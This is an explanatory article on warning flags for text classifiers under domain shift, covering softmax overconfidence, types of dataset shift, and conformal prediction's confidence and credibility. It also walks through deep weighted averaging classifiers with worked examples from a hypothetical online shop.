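# Flagging when a text classifier's prediction should not be trusted: credibility scores and conformal methods under domain shift

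## Text classifiers, shifted data and the purpose of a warning flag

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed list of categories. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are the tools that companies use to sort mail and social scientists use to measure the tone of news coverage. A classifier returns a category for any text, even one on a subject absent from its training examples. A warning flag is a second output, which signals that nobody should rely on the category given to a particular text without checking it further.

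Text classifiers need warning flags because developers usually fit and test them on a single collection of texts, and users then apply them to texts from somewhere else. Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2026), in *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, point out that this mismatch arises naturally, since people always find new topics to discuss. Performance can drop sharply as a result. Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, tested twelve methods on ten collections of real and fake news. DeBERTa, a pretrained language model that they trained further for the task, reached a perfect F1 score of 1.0 (F1 combines precision and recall) on unseen articles from one of the collections, Isot. When they trained it on Isot and tested it on the other collections, it averaged 0.47 on those with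 broad subject matter and 0.46 on those about a single topic or event, roughly what guessing would achieve. Isot probably exaggerates the effect, because it contains quirks that separate fake from real news only in that collection. Still, the perfect score did not show how badly the classifier would do elsewhere, and the classifier continued to label every article "real" or "fake".

### From a text to a probability

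Take an online shop that sorts customer complaints into three classes: billing, delivery and faulty goods. Its classifier works in stages. It first turns the complaint into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that one can measure distances between texts. In older systems the list simply records which words of a fixed vocabulary occur. In newer ones a language model produces a few hundred numbers that also reflect word order and context. The classifier then computes one score per class, a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding plus a constant, and converts the scores into probabilities. Chen, Card and Jurafsky (2022), in *Modular Domain Adaptation*, write the whole procedure in one line:

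p = softmax(b + f(x)ᵀW)

Here f(x) is the embedding of text x, W holds the weights, b holds the constants, and p is the list of class probabilities. The softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities add up to one. Scores of 3 for billing, 1 for delivery and 0 for faulty goods become probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent.

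Suppose somebody sends a job application to the complaints address, and the three scores are −4, −6 and −7. Each is seven points lower than before, which is appropriate because the application resembles no complaint. The softmax still gives 84, 11 and 4 per cent, because a change shared by all the scores cancels in the division. A high softmax probability therefore shows that one known class fits much better than the others, but not whether any of them fits well. The known classes share the whole probability, so none is left for "none of these".

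In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this their main argument against using a classifier's uncertainty to find foreign inputs. A network that separates cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has the features the network uses to tell the two animals apart. Their test on text used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar sentence pairs passed. Between 95 and 96 per cent of pairs from SNLI, a collection written around image captions, also passed, which is what a score with no information would produce. For QNLI, a collection built from questions about Wikipedia articles, the figure was 83 to 88 per cent. Skipping the division and using the raw scores, the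 obvious remedy for the cancelling described above, made almost no difference on SNLI and slightly worsened the result on QNLI.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each, apart from a constant offset. An input that keeps moving outwards in a fixed direction eventually enters an unbounded region and stays there. The gaps between the class scores then grow in proportion to distance, and the softmax probability of one class approaches 100 per cent. The proof covers almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights. Hein and colleagues contrast this with networks whose scores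 are sums of terms that fade with distance from each training example. Far from the training data, those scores all shrink to zero, and each of K classes receives a probability close to 1/K. The ReLU theorem requires an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixels have a fixed range, or to sentences, which also cannot move arbitrarily far from the training data. It is better read as an explanation of why nothing in the usual design forces confidence down than as a prediction about any given text.

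Softmax probabilities can still be useful as a warning. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average probability of 91 per cent, which is far too high if read as a degree of certainty. But real digits scored higher still, so ranking inputs by probability was still useful. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs moderately well on standard image benchmarks, and attributes this to deeper networks on harder tasks, which tend to map such inputs to low-confidence regions. How well this carries over to text varies considerably from one pair of collections to the next.

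Distances between embeddings are the natural alternative, but they can only show that an input is unusual if the embeddings preserve the features that make it so. Embeddings are trained only to separate the known classes, and may lose those features. Li and colleagues trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The embeddings of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and a standard distance score told the two apart hardly better than chance.

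### Three collections of examples

Building and checking a flag takes three separate sets of labelled texts. Developers fit the classifier's weights on the training data. They keep a calibration set out of training and compare new texts with it to compute credibility, which measures how unusual a new text looks beside the calibration examples. They use the test data at the end to measure how well everything works. Developers keep the sets separate because a classifier usually performs better on the texts it was trained on than on new ones. Dell'Oglio and colleagues, for instance, put 60 per cent of most collections into training, 20 per cent into a validation set and 20 per cent into testing. A validation set also stays out of training, but developers use it to choose settings rather than to compare with new texts.

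All three usually come from the same source and period, so a good test result is evidence of how well the classifier will handle similar texts, but only weak evidence for other texts.

### How the data can shift

Domain shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. A difference that arises over time is called temporal shift. Researchers also group shifts by whether the change is in the texts, the proportions of the classes, or the rule that links a text to its correct label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) defines these types in terms of probabilities, with x for a text and y for its label. The online shop can illustrate each one.

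**Covariate shift** is a change in p(x), the mix of texts, while p(y | x), the chance of each label given the text, stays the same. For example, the shop launches a phone app, and customers start sending short messages full of abbreviations instead of long letters. A message about a lost parcel still belongs under delivery, but the classifier may misclassify it because it only approximates the correct rule and had few short messages to learn from.

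**Label shift** is a change in p(y), the proportions of the classes, while p(x | y), the kind of text found within each class, stays the same. A courier strike multiplies the delivery complaints, though each one reads like the delivery complaints of last year. Every text looks familiar, yet the right probabilities move. Suppose the wording "refund my express fee, the parcel came late" is equally common among billing complaints and delivery complaints. If the two classes are the same size, the chance that such a message belongs under delivery is 50 per cent. Once delivery complaints outnumber billing complaints four to one, it is 80 per cent, and a classifier from before the strike still returns 50. (Older papers often call this prior probability shift.)

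**Concept shift** is a change in p(y | x). For example, if the shop reassigns disputes over delivery fees from billing to the delivery team, the same sentence has a new correct label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses a strict definition in which the mix of texts stays exactly the same. Under that definition, comparing new texts with old ones cannot reveal the change, so somebody has to look at new labels to detect it.

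The appearance of a new subject fits none of these cases neatly. If the shop suffers a data leak, customers will write about it, but the classifier has no class for that subject, so every answer it can give is wrong.

Real shifts usually involve several changes at once. Dell'Oglio and colleagues list topic, genre, platform, period and labelling policy among the differences between their news collections, and say that their experiments cannot separate the causes. Chen and colleagues partly isolated one cause by building a version of their classifier that takes the class proportions of a new domain as an input. With the true proportions supplied, average accuracy on unfamiliar domains rose from 59.9 to 62.2 per cent for the framing of news articles, and from 78.9 to 81.9 per cent for sentiment. These gains suggest that changes in class proportions explain some of the accuracy lost on new domains,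 but not most of it.

### Foreign texts and wrong answers

Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished between detecting text from outside the training domain and detecting text that the classifier gets wrong. These cases overlap, but a flag for out-of-domain text can miss errors on in-domain text and can also mark text that the classifier labels correctly.

The clearest evidence comes from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021), which trained a classifier to tell positive from negative movie reviews and then tested it on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Accuracy was 93.8 per cent on movies and 94.4 per cent on Yelp. A language model trained on the movie reviews could separate the two sources almost perfectly by how predictable the wording was, but words of praise and complaint are much the same for films and restaurants. If a flag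 had caught every Yelp review, about 94 per cent of the flagged predictions would have been correct.

In the same study, however, a classifier of sentence pairs trained on the SNLI dataset was 90.1 per cent accurate on SNLI but only 67.5 per cent accurate on another dataset, RTE. A classifier trained on RTE did better on SNLI (82.0 per cent) than on RTE (75.1 per cent), presumably because the SNLI pairs are easier.

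Classifiers also mislabel familiar texts. Hendrycks and Gimpel's movie-review classifier mislabelled 11.9 per cent of reviews from the same source as its training data, with an average softmax probability of 74 per cent on its mistakes. Some texts are ambiguous. "You charged me twice for a kettle that came late and broken" could go to any of the shop's three teams, and more training data will not determine which is right. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity rejection, for texts in a region where the classifier cannot recover the right label, from novelty rejection, for texts too unlike the training examples.

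A score can do one of these jobs well and the other badly. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 newsgroup subjects and held back five. They measured the softmax probability by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text that should be flagged looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen text that should not, where 50 per cent is a coin toss and 100 is perfect. The AUROC was 89 per cent for finding mistakes on the familiar subjects and 75 per cent for finding texts on the five unseen subjects. On Arora and colleagues' Yelp reviews, it was only 57.5 per cent for detecting foreign text. That low figure matters less if the aim is to warn of mistakes, because the foreign text caused few extra mistakes.

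Whether a flag should mark likely errors or text unlike the test data depends on what the user needs. If they need correct labels this afternoon, they care about errors, and flagging unfamiliar text that is easy to classify wastes a reviewer's time. A person responsible for the system over a year also has reason to care about unfamiliar text, even when the classifier labels it correctly, because the test data gave no grounds for expecting that.

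### What a flag sets off, and how to score it

The simplest response to a flag is to abstain and return no category. More often, the text goes to a person. The shop's staff read the flagged complaints and route them by hand, while the rest go through automatically. Arora and colleagues mention a third option, gathering more information before deciding, which for the shop might mean asking the customer a question. Flagged texts are also good candidates for relabelling by staff, after which developers add them to the training data or revise the list of classes.

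Each of these responses takes time, so a flag must be useful enough to justify it. The following invented counts describe 1,000 messages to the shop, including 100 from customers of another company the shop has just bought.

| Messages | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In-domain, classified correctly | 27 | 813 | 840 |
| In-domain, misclassified | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Foreign, classified correctly | 40 | 30 | 70 |
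| Foreign, misclassified | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of in-domain texts that the system flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 per cent. The detection rate is the share of texts deserving a flag that receive one. It depends on which texts the flag is meant to catch, so a reported rate means almost nothing without a named target. In this case it is 60 of 100, or 60 per cent, for foreign messages and 38 of 90, or 42 per cent, for misclassified messages.

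The two rates also don't reflect how rare foreign messages are. In the table, 60 of the 105 flags fall on foreign messages. If only 10 messages in 1,000 were foreign and the rates stayed the same, about six flags would be right and about fifty would be false alarms, so the flag would seem useless to the staff who answer it.

Both rates also depend on the threshold, since a stricter one flags more texts of every kind. The AUROC summarises all thresholds in one number, which is convenient for comparing scores but less useful for running a system, which has to use a single threshold. Some researchers therefore fix one rate and report the other. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, then report the share of foreign inputs that also pass. Arora and colleagues, in a supplementary measure, set it to catch 95 per cent of foreign texts and report the rate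 of false alarms.

For a user who mainly wants correct labels, the most direct measure is the error rate among accepted texts as the system rejects more of them. One ranks the texts from most to least suspicious, removes them in that order, and plots the error rate of those that remain. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses this error-reject curve, while Hendrickx and colleagues describe the accuracy-reject curve, which plots accuracy instead. In the table, the shop starts with 90 errors in 1,000 messages, or 9 per cent. After it sends the 105 flagged messages to staff, 52 errors remain among 895, or 5.8 per cent. Flagging at random would have left the rate near 9 per cent, and a perfect error detector would have brought it to zero with 90 flags. The error rate should be read together with the share of messages rejected, because a system that accepts almost nothing can reach a very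 low error rate and still leave staff to sort nearly all the messages.

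## How conformal prediction computes credibility

A raw measure of how unusual a text looks is hard to interpret. If a new complaint lies at a distance of 3.4 from the nearest training text, the shop's staff cannot tell whether 3.4 is large. Conformal prediction solves this by ranking the new text among labelled texts from the classifier's own domain, and credibility is computed from these ranks. If only one labelled text in twenty lies further out, the new one is unusual, whatever the units of distance. The method works with any classifier and any measure of how unusual a text is, but its guarantee depends on an assumption about how the new texts relate to the labelled ones.

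### From strangeness to rank

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their colleagues and students developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s onwards. Split conformal prediction is the simplest version to run. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) trace it to work by Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. The method has five steps.

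1. Hold out n labelled texts as the calibration set, and train the classifier on the rest.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number for how strange text x looks when paired with label y. Higher is stranger.
3. Score each calibration text with its true label, which gives n numbers s₁, …, sₙ.
4. When a new text x arrives, score it with every candidate label y in turn.
5. For each label, count the calibration scores that are at least as large as the new one, and compute

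p(y) = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ s(x, y)) / (n + 1)

The conformal p-value of label y, p(y), is the share of the n + 1 texts (the n calibration texts and the new one) that are at least as strange as the new text. A low value means that the new text, with that label, looks strange compared with the calibration texts, whose labels are known to be right.

Developers can use any score they can compute from a text and a label, such as the negative of the classifier's probability for the label or a distance between embeddings. Steps 1 to 3 happen once. After that, each new text requires one score and one count per label, which takes little computation even for a large neural network. However, the calibration texts can no longer be used for training.

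Some published versions of the formula omit the two ones. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019), which introduced DWACs, divides the plain count by n. Without the ones, a text stranger than every calibration text gets a p-value of zero. The difference is negligible with thousands of calibration texts. With only 19, an ordinary text with its correct label would be the strangest of the twenty, and so get a p-value of zero, about 5 per cent of the time, which should never happen with a valid p-value.

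### A worked example

Suppose the shop first sorts its mail into complaints (label A) and orders (label B), and has kept 19 calibration texts. As its nonconformity score it uses the distance from a text's embedding to the nearest training text with the given label. The 19 calibration scores, in order, are

0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5, 2.8, 3.9.

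A new message lies 3.4 from the nearest complaint and 6.2 from the nearest order.

| Candidate label | Score of the new text | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A (complaint) | 3.4 | 1 | (1 + 1)/20 = 0.10 |
| B (order) | 6.2 | 0 | (1 + 0)/20 = 0.05 |

The predicted label is the one with the largest p-value, here A. Credibility is that p-value, 0.10. Confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value, 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

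The prediction has high confidence because label B can be ruled out, even though label A fits the message poorly. Any text that is strange under every label gets high confidence, since the runner-up label also fits badly. Confidence alone would therefore make the most unusual messages look the safest. Credibility is needed to distinguish a clear complaint from a message that is neither a complaint nor an order.

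Ambiguous texts produce the opposite pattern. A message in which a customer complains about one parcel and orders another might have p-values of 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B. Credibility is 0.80, since the message looks quite ordinary, but confidence is only 0.30.

The example also shows that credibility values are coarse when the calibration set is small. No p-value can fall below 1/(n + 1), which is 0.05 here, so a rule that flags messages with credibility of 0.01 or less would never flag any message, however unusual. The shop needs at least 99 calibration texts to use that threshold.

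### Where the two terms come from

These definitions of confidence and credibility go back to *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, 1999), which credits a 1998 algorithm by Gammerman, Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik with already producing both values. Saunders and colleagues used support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible gap. Training gives each example a weight, and a large weight means the example is hard to fit. They added the new example to the training data once with each candidate label, retrained the machine each time, and ranked the new example's weight among all the others. This older procedure, now known as full conformal prediction, uses every labelled example for both training and comparison. It also requires retraining for each candidate label of each new text, which is impractical for most neural networks.

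They added credibility because of the pattern in the worked example. If the best label has a p-value of 0.3 and the other at most 0.05, confidence is at least 95 per cent, even though the example is rather strange under either label. They proposed that users reject predictions whose credibility falls below a threshold, and set that threshold higher where mistakes are more serious.

In their main test, Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier on 500 handwritten digits to tell eights from other digits, then had it classify 100 more. It misclassified three, with confidence of 95, 96 and 99 per cent and credibility of 4.6, 4.5 and 0.8 per cent. Rejecting predictions with credibility below 5 per cent would have caught all three errors. But three errors are a very small sample, and Saunders and colleagues give no credibility values for the 97 correct predictions, so the test does not show how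 many of those would also have been rejected.

Gammerman and Vovk, in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, give a fuller example from the same US Postal Service digits. For one badly written six, the p-values of the ten possible digits ran from 0.32 to 1.43 per cent. Four had the largest p-value, so the prediction was "four", with a confidence of 98.93 per cent and a credibility of 1.43 per cent. The correct label had a p-value of 0.38 per cent. Gammerman and Vovk read these low p-values as a sign that the image itself was strange, and they expect very low credibility when a digit classifier is given a letter of the alphabet.

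### Prediction sets, including empty ones

Most work on conformal prediction reports a prediction set rather than credibility. The set contains every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen error level ε, so raising ε can remove labels but never add them. In the worked example, the set is {A, B} at an error level of 0.04, {A} at 0.05, and empty at 0.10, which neither p-value exceeds.

Gammerman and Vovk illustrate this with a patient who came to hospital with acute abdominal pain and had nine possible diagnoses. Dyspepsia had a p-value of 80.56 per cent, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) 5.72 per cent, and each of the others less than 3 per cent. At an error level of 10 per cent, the prediction set contains only dyspepsia, which was correct. At 5 per cent it also contains cholecystitis, and at 1 per cent it grows to five diagnoses.

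Confidence and credibility summarise the prediction sets at all error levels in two numbers. Credibility is the lowest error level at which the set is empty. Confidence is one minus the lowest error level at which the set contains at most one label. Flagging a text when its credibility is at most ε is therefore the same as flagging it when its prediction set at level ε is empty.

An empty set is a useful flag because it means that every available label would make the text stranger than nearly all the calibration texts. If the text belongs to the domain, the empty set is certainly wrong as a prediction, since some label must be right.

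### The guarantee and its proof

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. The calibration texts and the new text, each with its true label, are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) imagine writing each example on a tile and shaking the tiles in a bag. If the examples are exchangeable, a person who looks into the bag cannot tell which tile came last, because each is equally likely to be the last one. Texts drawn independently from one unchanging source meet this condition.

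The p-value of the true label is at most ε with probability at most ε. The proof takes four steps.

1. Take the n calibration scores and add the new text's score with its true label. Nobody knows that label yet, but the score exists all the same. The scoring rule was fixed before anyone looked at these n + 1 texts and treats them all alike, so if the texts are exchangeable, their scores are too.
2. By the formula, the true label's p-value is at most ε exactly when no more than ε(n + 1) of the n + 1 scores are at least as large as the new text's score, counting that score itself. Write k for ε(n + 1) rounded down.
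3. At most k of the n + 1 scores can have so few scores at or above them. To see why, pick out all the scores that do, and take the smallest. The others picked out are at least as large, so they are among the k or fewer scores at or above it.
4. Exchangeability makes the new text equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 scores. The chance that it holds one of those picked out is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is at most ε.

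The argument allows for ties and does not depend on how good the classifier is or what the score measures. It also implies the better-known guarantee about prediction sets. A set at level ε misses the true label exactly when that label's p-value is at most ε, so the chance that the set contains the true label, called the coverage, is at least 1 − ε. When ties cannot happen, the inequality in step 4 becomes an equality. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) gives the coverage as b/(n + 1), where b is (1 − ε)(n + 1) rounded up. With 19 calibration texts and ε = 0.10, the coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90 per cent.

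Step 1 fails if the calibration texts influenced the classifier. The calibration scores would then tend to be too low, and ordinary new texts would look strange by comparison. Milder forms of reuse are common. Card and colleagues, for example, also used their calibration set to decide when to stop training. The effect is probably small, but the proof does not cover such reuse.

### What the guarantee gives a flag

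Credibility is the largest p-value among the candidate labels, so it is never smaller than the p-value of the true label. If credibility is at most ε, the true label's p-value must be at most ε as well. In symbols, with y* for the true label,

P(credibility ≤ ε) ≤ P(p(y*) ≤ ε) ≤ ε

Gammerman and Vovk state this bound. If the shop receives 1,000 in-domain messages and flags those with a credibility of 0.05 or less, it should expect no more than 50 false alarms on average. The bound holds even if the new messages are unlabeled and the classifier is poor.

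The real rate is often well below the bound, because a text is not flagged if any label fits it, even a wrong one. Shafer and Vovk drew 1,000 random samples of 25 flowers from a collection of 100 irises of two species, and each time predicted the species of the last flower from its sepal length and the data on the other 24. At an error level of 8 per cent, up to 80 empty sets would have been within the bound, but three different nonconformity scores produced only 9, 49 and 1.

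The bound applies only to false alarms and gives no information about the detection rate. For example, suppose a developer assigns a nonconformity score of 7 to every text with every label. All the scores tie, every p-value is (1 + n)/(n + 1) = 1, and the flag never goes up. The guarantee holds because there are no false alarms, but the flag detects nothing. The proof does not cover foreign texts because it assumes that the new text is exchangeable with the calibration texts, and a foreign text is not. If none of the known classes is right for a foreign text, it also has no true label whose p-value could be bounded. How many foreign texts get a low credibility depends entirely on the score and must be measured by experiment. Experiments are also needed to find out how many misclassified texts a flag catches, since a misclassified text can easily have a high credibility.

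When exchangeability fails, the bound on false alarms no longer holds. The postal digits consist of 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images, which differ systematically. Shafer and Vovk predicted the digits one by one, using all the earlier ones each time, at an error level of 5 per cent. When they shuffled the images first, the prediction sets left out the true digit 5 per cent of the time, and about 3 per cent of the sets were empty. In the original order, the error rate was 5 per cent in the first part and 8 per cent in the second, while the share of empty sets rose from 3.6 to 7.1 per cent. The flag therefore responded to the change but gave little warning of errors, since 99 per cent of the single-label predictions in the second part were correct.

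### How not to read the numbers

Credibility is not the probability that the prediction is right, although it is easily misread that way. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) comes close to this misreading when it describes a prediction as "more likely" correct the nearer its credibility is to one. That may hold as a rough tendency for many classifiers, but a correct prediction can still have low credibility. Suppose a classifier never makes a mistake because the true label always has the largest p-value. Credibility then equals the true label's p-value, which, ties aside, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for in-domain texts. A tenth of those texts would have a credibility of 0.10 or less, even though every prediction would be right. In contrast, the prediction for the customer's mixed message had a credibility of 0.80, although the choice between the two labels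 was close to a coin toss.

Credibility also depends on which nonconformity score is used. For one iris with an unusually long sepal, Shafer and Vovk's three scores all led to the same correct prediction, with credibilities of 32, 8 and 100 per cent. The figures differ because each ranks the flower's strangeness by a different score, so they cannot all be the probability that the prediction is right.

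The guarantee does not imply that 92 per cent of predictions with 92 per cent confidence will be correct, although Card and colleagues write that one would expect this for data drawn independently from one source. The irises are a counterexample. At an error level of 8 per cent, a prediction whose set contains a single label has confidence of at least 92 per cent and credibility above 8 per cent. Such predictions were correct 84, 93 and 82 per cent of the time under the three scores.

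The shortfall arises because the guarantee applies to all the sets taken together. Under the score that gave 84 per cent, 795 of the 1,000 sets contained both species, so they could not be wrong, and they raised the overall coverage to 96 per cent. Only 196 sets named a single species, and 32 of those were wrong. The proof does show that at most 8 per cent of all texts can have both a wrong prediction and a confidence of at least 92 per cent, because when a prediction is wrong, the true label has at best the second-largest p-value. If only a fifth of the texts reach that confidence, up to 40 per cent of their predictions could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

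Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found several publications that accept only single-label sets in order to raise accuracy, which they consider an incorrect use of the method. In their two-class example, a system could reach 90 per cent coverage by returning a correct single label in 80 per cent of cases, a wrong one in 10 per cent and both labels in 10 per cent. It could also reach 90 per cent coverage by returning both labels in 90 per cent of cases and a wrong single label in the other 10 per cent, so that every single-label prediction would be wrong. In practice, single-label predictions do tend to be more accurate than the rest, but Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's own probabilities, which a user could threshold directly.

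Coverage is also an average over texts, so it can hide large differences between groups. Mehrtens and colleagues tested this on photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. Overall coverage met its target, but the sets covered ordinary moles more often than required and the other six classes, including melanoma, less often. A flag's false alarm rate can hide similar differences. Suppose a tenth of the shop's customers write in a second language, and the flag raises false alarms on 23 per cent of their messages and 3 per cent of everyone else's. The average would be 5 per cent, within the flag's bound, but nearly a quarter of the second-language customers' messages would go to a slower queue. The shop can calibrate separately for each group or class, but each then needs enough calibration texts of its own, and these are hardest to find for the rare groups that need them most.

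The stated rate describes the procedure over many uses, not a single text once its p-values are known. Shafer and Vovk point out that a 95 per cent prediction set is a fair bet at 19 to 1 before anybody has seen the data. Afterwards, the set may be empty, which makes it certainly wrong, or contain every label, which makes it certainly right.

Those uses include fresh draws of the calibration set, although a working system normally draws one and keeps it. With 19 calibration texts and ε = 0.05, the true label's p-value is at or below the threshold when the new text scores higher than all 19. Suppose all 19 come from the less strange 90 per cent of the shop's mail, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 per cent. The true label then gets a p-value of 0.05 for more than a tenth of all future in-domain messages, twice the nominal rate, and the shop cannot detect this from the calibration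 set itself. A larger calibration set reduces this risk. With 999 texts drawn independently, and no ties, the long-run rate for a given calibration set lies between about 3.7 and 6.4 per cent in 19 draws out of 20.

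## How a deep weighted averaging classifier predicts

The deep weighted averaging classifier (DWAC), which Card and colleagues presented in January 2019 at FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, predicts by a weighted vote. Every training text counts towards its own label, and texts closer to the new one count for more. DWAC therefore uses its training texts for every prediction, while an ordinary classifier doesn't use them after its weights have been fitted. A flag can respond to distance from the training data only if the system measures that distance, as DWAC does when it weights the votes.

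### Kernel regression

The vote comes from a method for predicting numbers that Élizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each published in 1964. Suppose the online shop wants to predict how many days a complaint will take to settle. It could average the times for past complaints, with more weight on those that resemble the new one. In symbols,

m̂(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the number of days that past complaint xᵢ took, and the kernel K is a function that turns the similarity of two complaints into a weight. If three past complaints took 2, 4 and 10 days and have weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the prediction is 4.2/1.3, or about 3.2 days. The formula follows from the definition of an average. The expected number of days for a complaint depends on how often each combination of complaint and duration occurs. These frequencies are not known exactly, but estimating them by placing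 a small bump around each past example gives the weighted average above.

The most common kernel is the Gaussian, which *Understanding the Mixture-of-Experts with Nadaraya-Watson Kernel* (2025) writes as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two examples. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. With a small bandwidth, the prediction depends mostly on the few nearest examples, and as the bandwidth grows, it approaches the plain average of all the examples.

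To predict a class instead of a number, the classifier replaces yᵢ with 1 if example i has a given label and 0 otherwise. The weighted average is then the share of the total weight on examples with that label. The shares for all the labels add up to one, so they can serve as class probabilities.

Kernel regression works poorly on raw text. The IMDB movie reviews that Card and colleagues used have a vocabulary of 112,000 words, so a list of which words occur in a review has 112,000 entries. With so many dimensions, even similar reviews have few words in common, and the distance between two reviews is a poor measure of their similarity. A DWAC avoids this problem by training a neural network to convert each text into a short embedding and measuring distances between the embeddings.

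### Replacing the softmax

The network that Card and colleagues used for text is small by current standards. It first replaces each word with a GloVe vector, a pretrained list of 300 numbers based on which words appear near it in Wikipedia and newswire text. A convolutional layer then passes 200 filters over the text, five words at a time. An attention mechanism, which learns how much each position matters, combines the results into one list of 200 numbers, f(x). A final linear step computes h = W f(x) + b.

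In an ordinary classifier, h holds one score per class, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A DWAC treats h as the coordinates of a point, so it can have any length. The probability of label k is

P(y = k | x) = Σ exp(−dᵢ²) over training texts with label k / Σ exp(−dᵢ²) over all training texts

where dᵢ is the distance between the new text's embedding and that of training text i. Card and colleagues write the Gaussian kernel with 2σ in place of the usual 2σ² and fix σ at ½, which leaves exp(−d²). They do not need to tune the bandwidth because the network can adjust the scale of the embeddings instead. Doubling every coordinate has the same effect as halving the bandwidth.

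Suppose the shop had only four training texts, at these distances from a new complaint:

| Label of training text | Distance | Weight, exp(−d²) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Billing | 0.5 | 0.779 |
| Billing | 1.0 | 0.368 |
| Delivery | 1.0 | 0.368 |
| Faulty goods | 2.0 | 0.018 |

The weights add up to 1.533. Billing has 1.147 of that, or 75 per cent; delivery has 24 per cent and faulty goods 1 per cent.

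With only one stored point per class, a DWAC would be an ordinary softmax over linear scores. The squared distance from h to class k's point hₖ expands to |h|² − 2h·hₖ + |hₖ|², and |h|² cancels in the division because it is the same for every class. A DWAC instead stores many points per class, which lets a class occupy several separate regions of the embedding space.

The division also brings back the weakness of softmax probabilities, which can stay high for a text far from all the training texts. If every squared distance in the table were larger by 9, each weight would shrink by a factor of about 8,100, but the probabilities would still be 75, 24 and 1 per cent. Very far from the training texts, the vote can even become more one-sided, because the difference between a new text's squared distances to two training texts usually grows as it moves away from both. Card and colleagues acknowledge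 that DWACs, like other deep classifiers, tend to give high probabilities to inputs unlike the training data. The total weight before the division does reflect the added distance, falling from 1.533 to about 0.0002 in this example, and their nonconformity score uses the undivided weight for each label.

Every training text contributes to the vote, so the class proportions of the training data directly affect the result. Where billing and delivery complaints overlap in the embedding space, a class with four times as many stored texts has about four times the weight. If a courier strike changes these proportions, the shop could reweight its stored texts to match without retraining the network. Wang and Sabuncu (2022) tested a nearly identical design on images in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*. They note that a user who knows that only certain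 classes are possible can restrict the vote to examples of those classes.

### Training with each text left out of its own vote

Ideally, training would use the same vote as prediction, over the whole training set. But each adjustment to the network changes all the embeddings, so every step would require embedding the entire training set again. Card and colleagues instead approximate the vote within minibatches, which are small random groups of training texts.

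1. Embed all the texts in the minibatch.
2. Compute the distance between every pair.
3. For each text, compute the vote of the other texts, leaving out the text itself.
4. Take the negative logarithm of the share that went to the correct label, and average it over the minibatch. This is the loss.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the loss, and move on to the next minibatch.

Step 3 leaves the text out of its own prediction because its distance from itself is zero, so it would add the maximum weight of 1 to its own correct label. The network could then bring the loss close to zero by spreading the training texts so far apart that none influenced another, without learning anything useful about new texts. When the text is left out, the loss falls only if texts with the same label move closer together relative to texts with other labels.

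Minibatches must be large enough for the number of classes. With 20 equally common classes and 32 texts in a minibatch, about a fifth of the texts would be the only one from their class. The formula would give their correct label a probability of zero, making the loss infinite. With 128 texts, this would happen to about one text in 700. Wang and Sabuncu instead draw a separate set of voting examples at each step and require it to include the class of the example being predicted.

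Like an ordinary classifier, the model is trained only to separate the known classes, so training does not ensure that it places a job application far from the complaints.

### What the vote costs

Each epoch, or pass through the training data, took about 50 per cent longer than for the equivalent softmax model, and the two models needed a similar number of epochs. Most of the extra time goes into embedding all the training texts after each epoch, which Card and colleagues must do to measure performance on the validation data. Computing the pairwise distances adds little time, since running the network usually takes far more computation.

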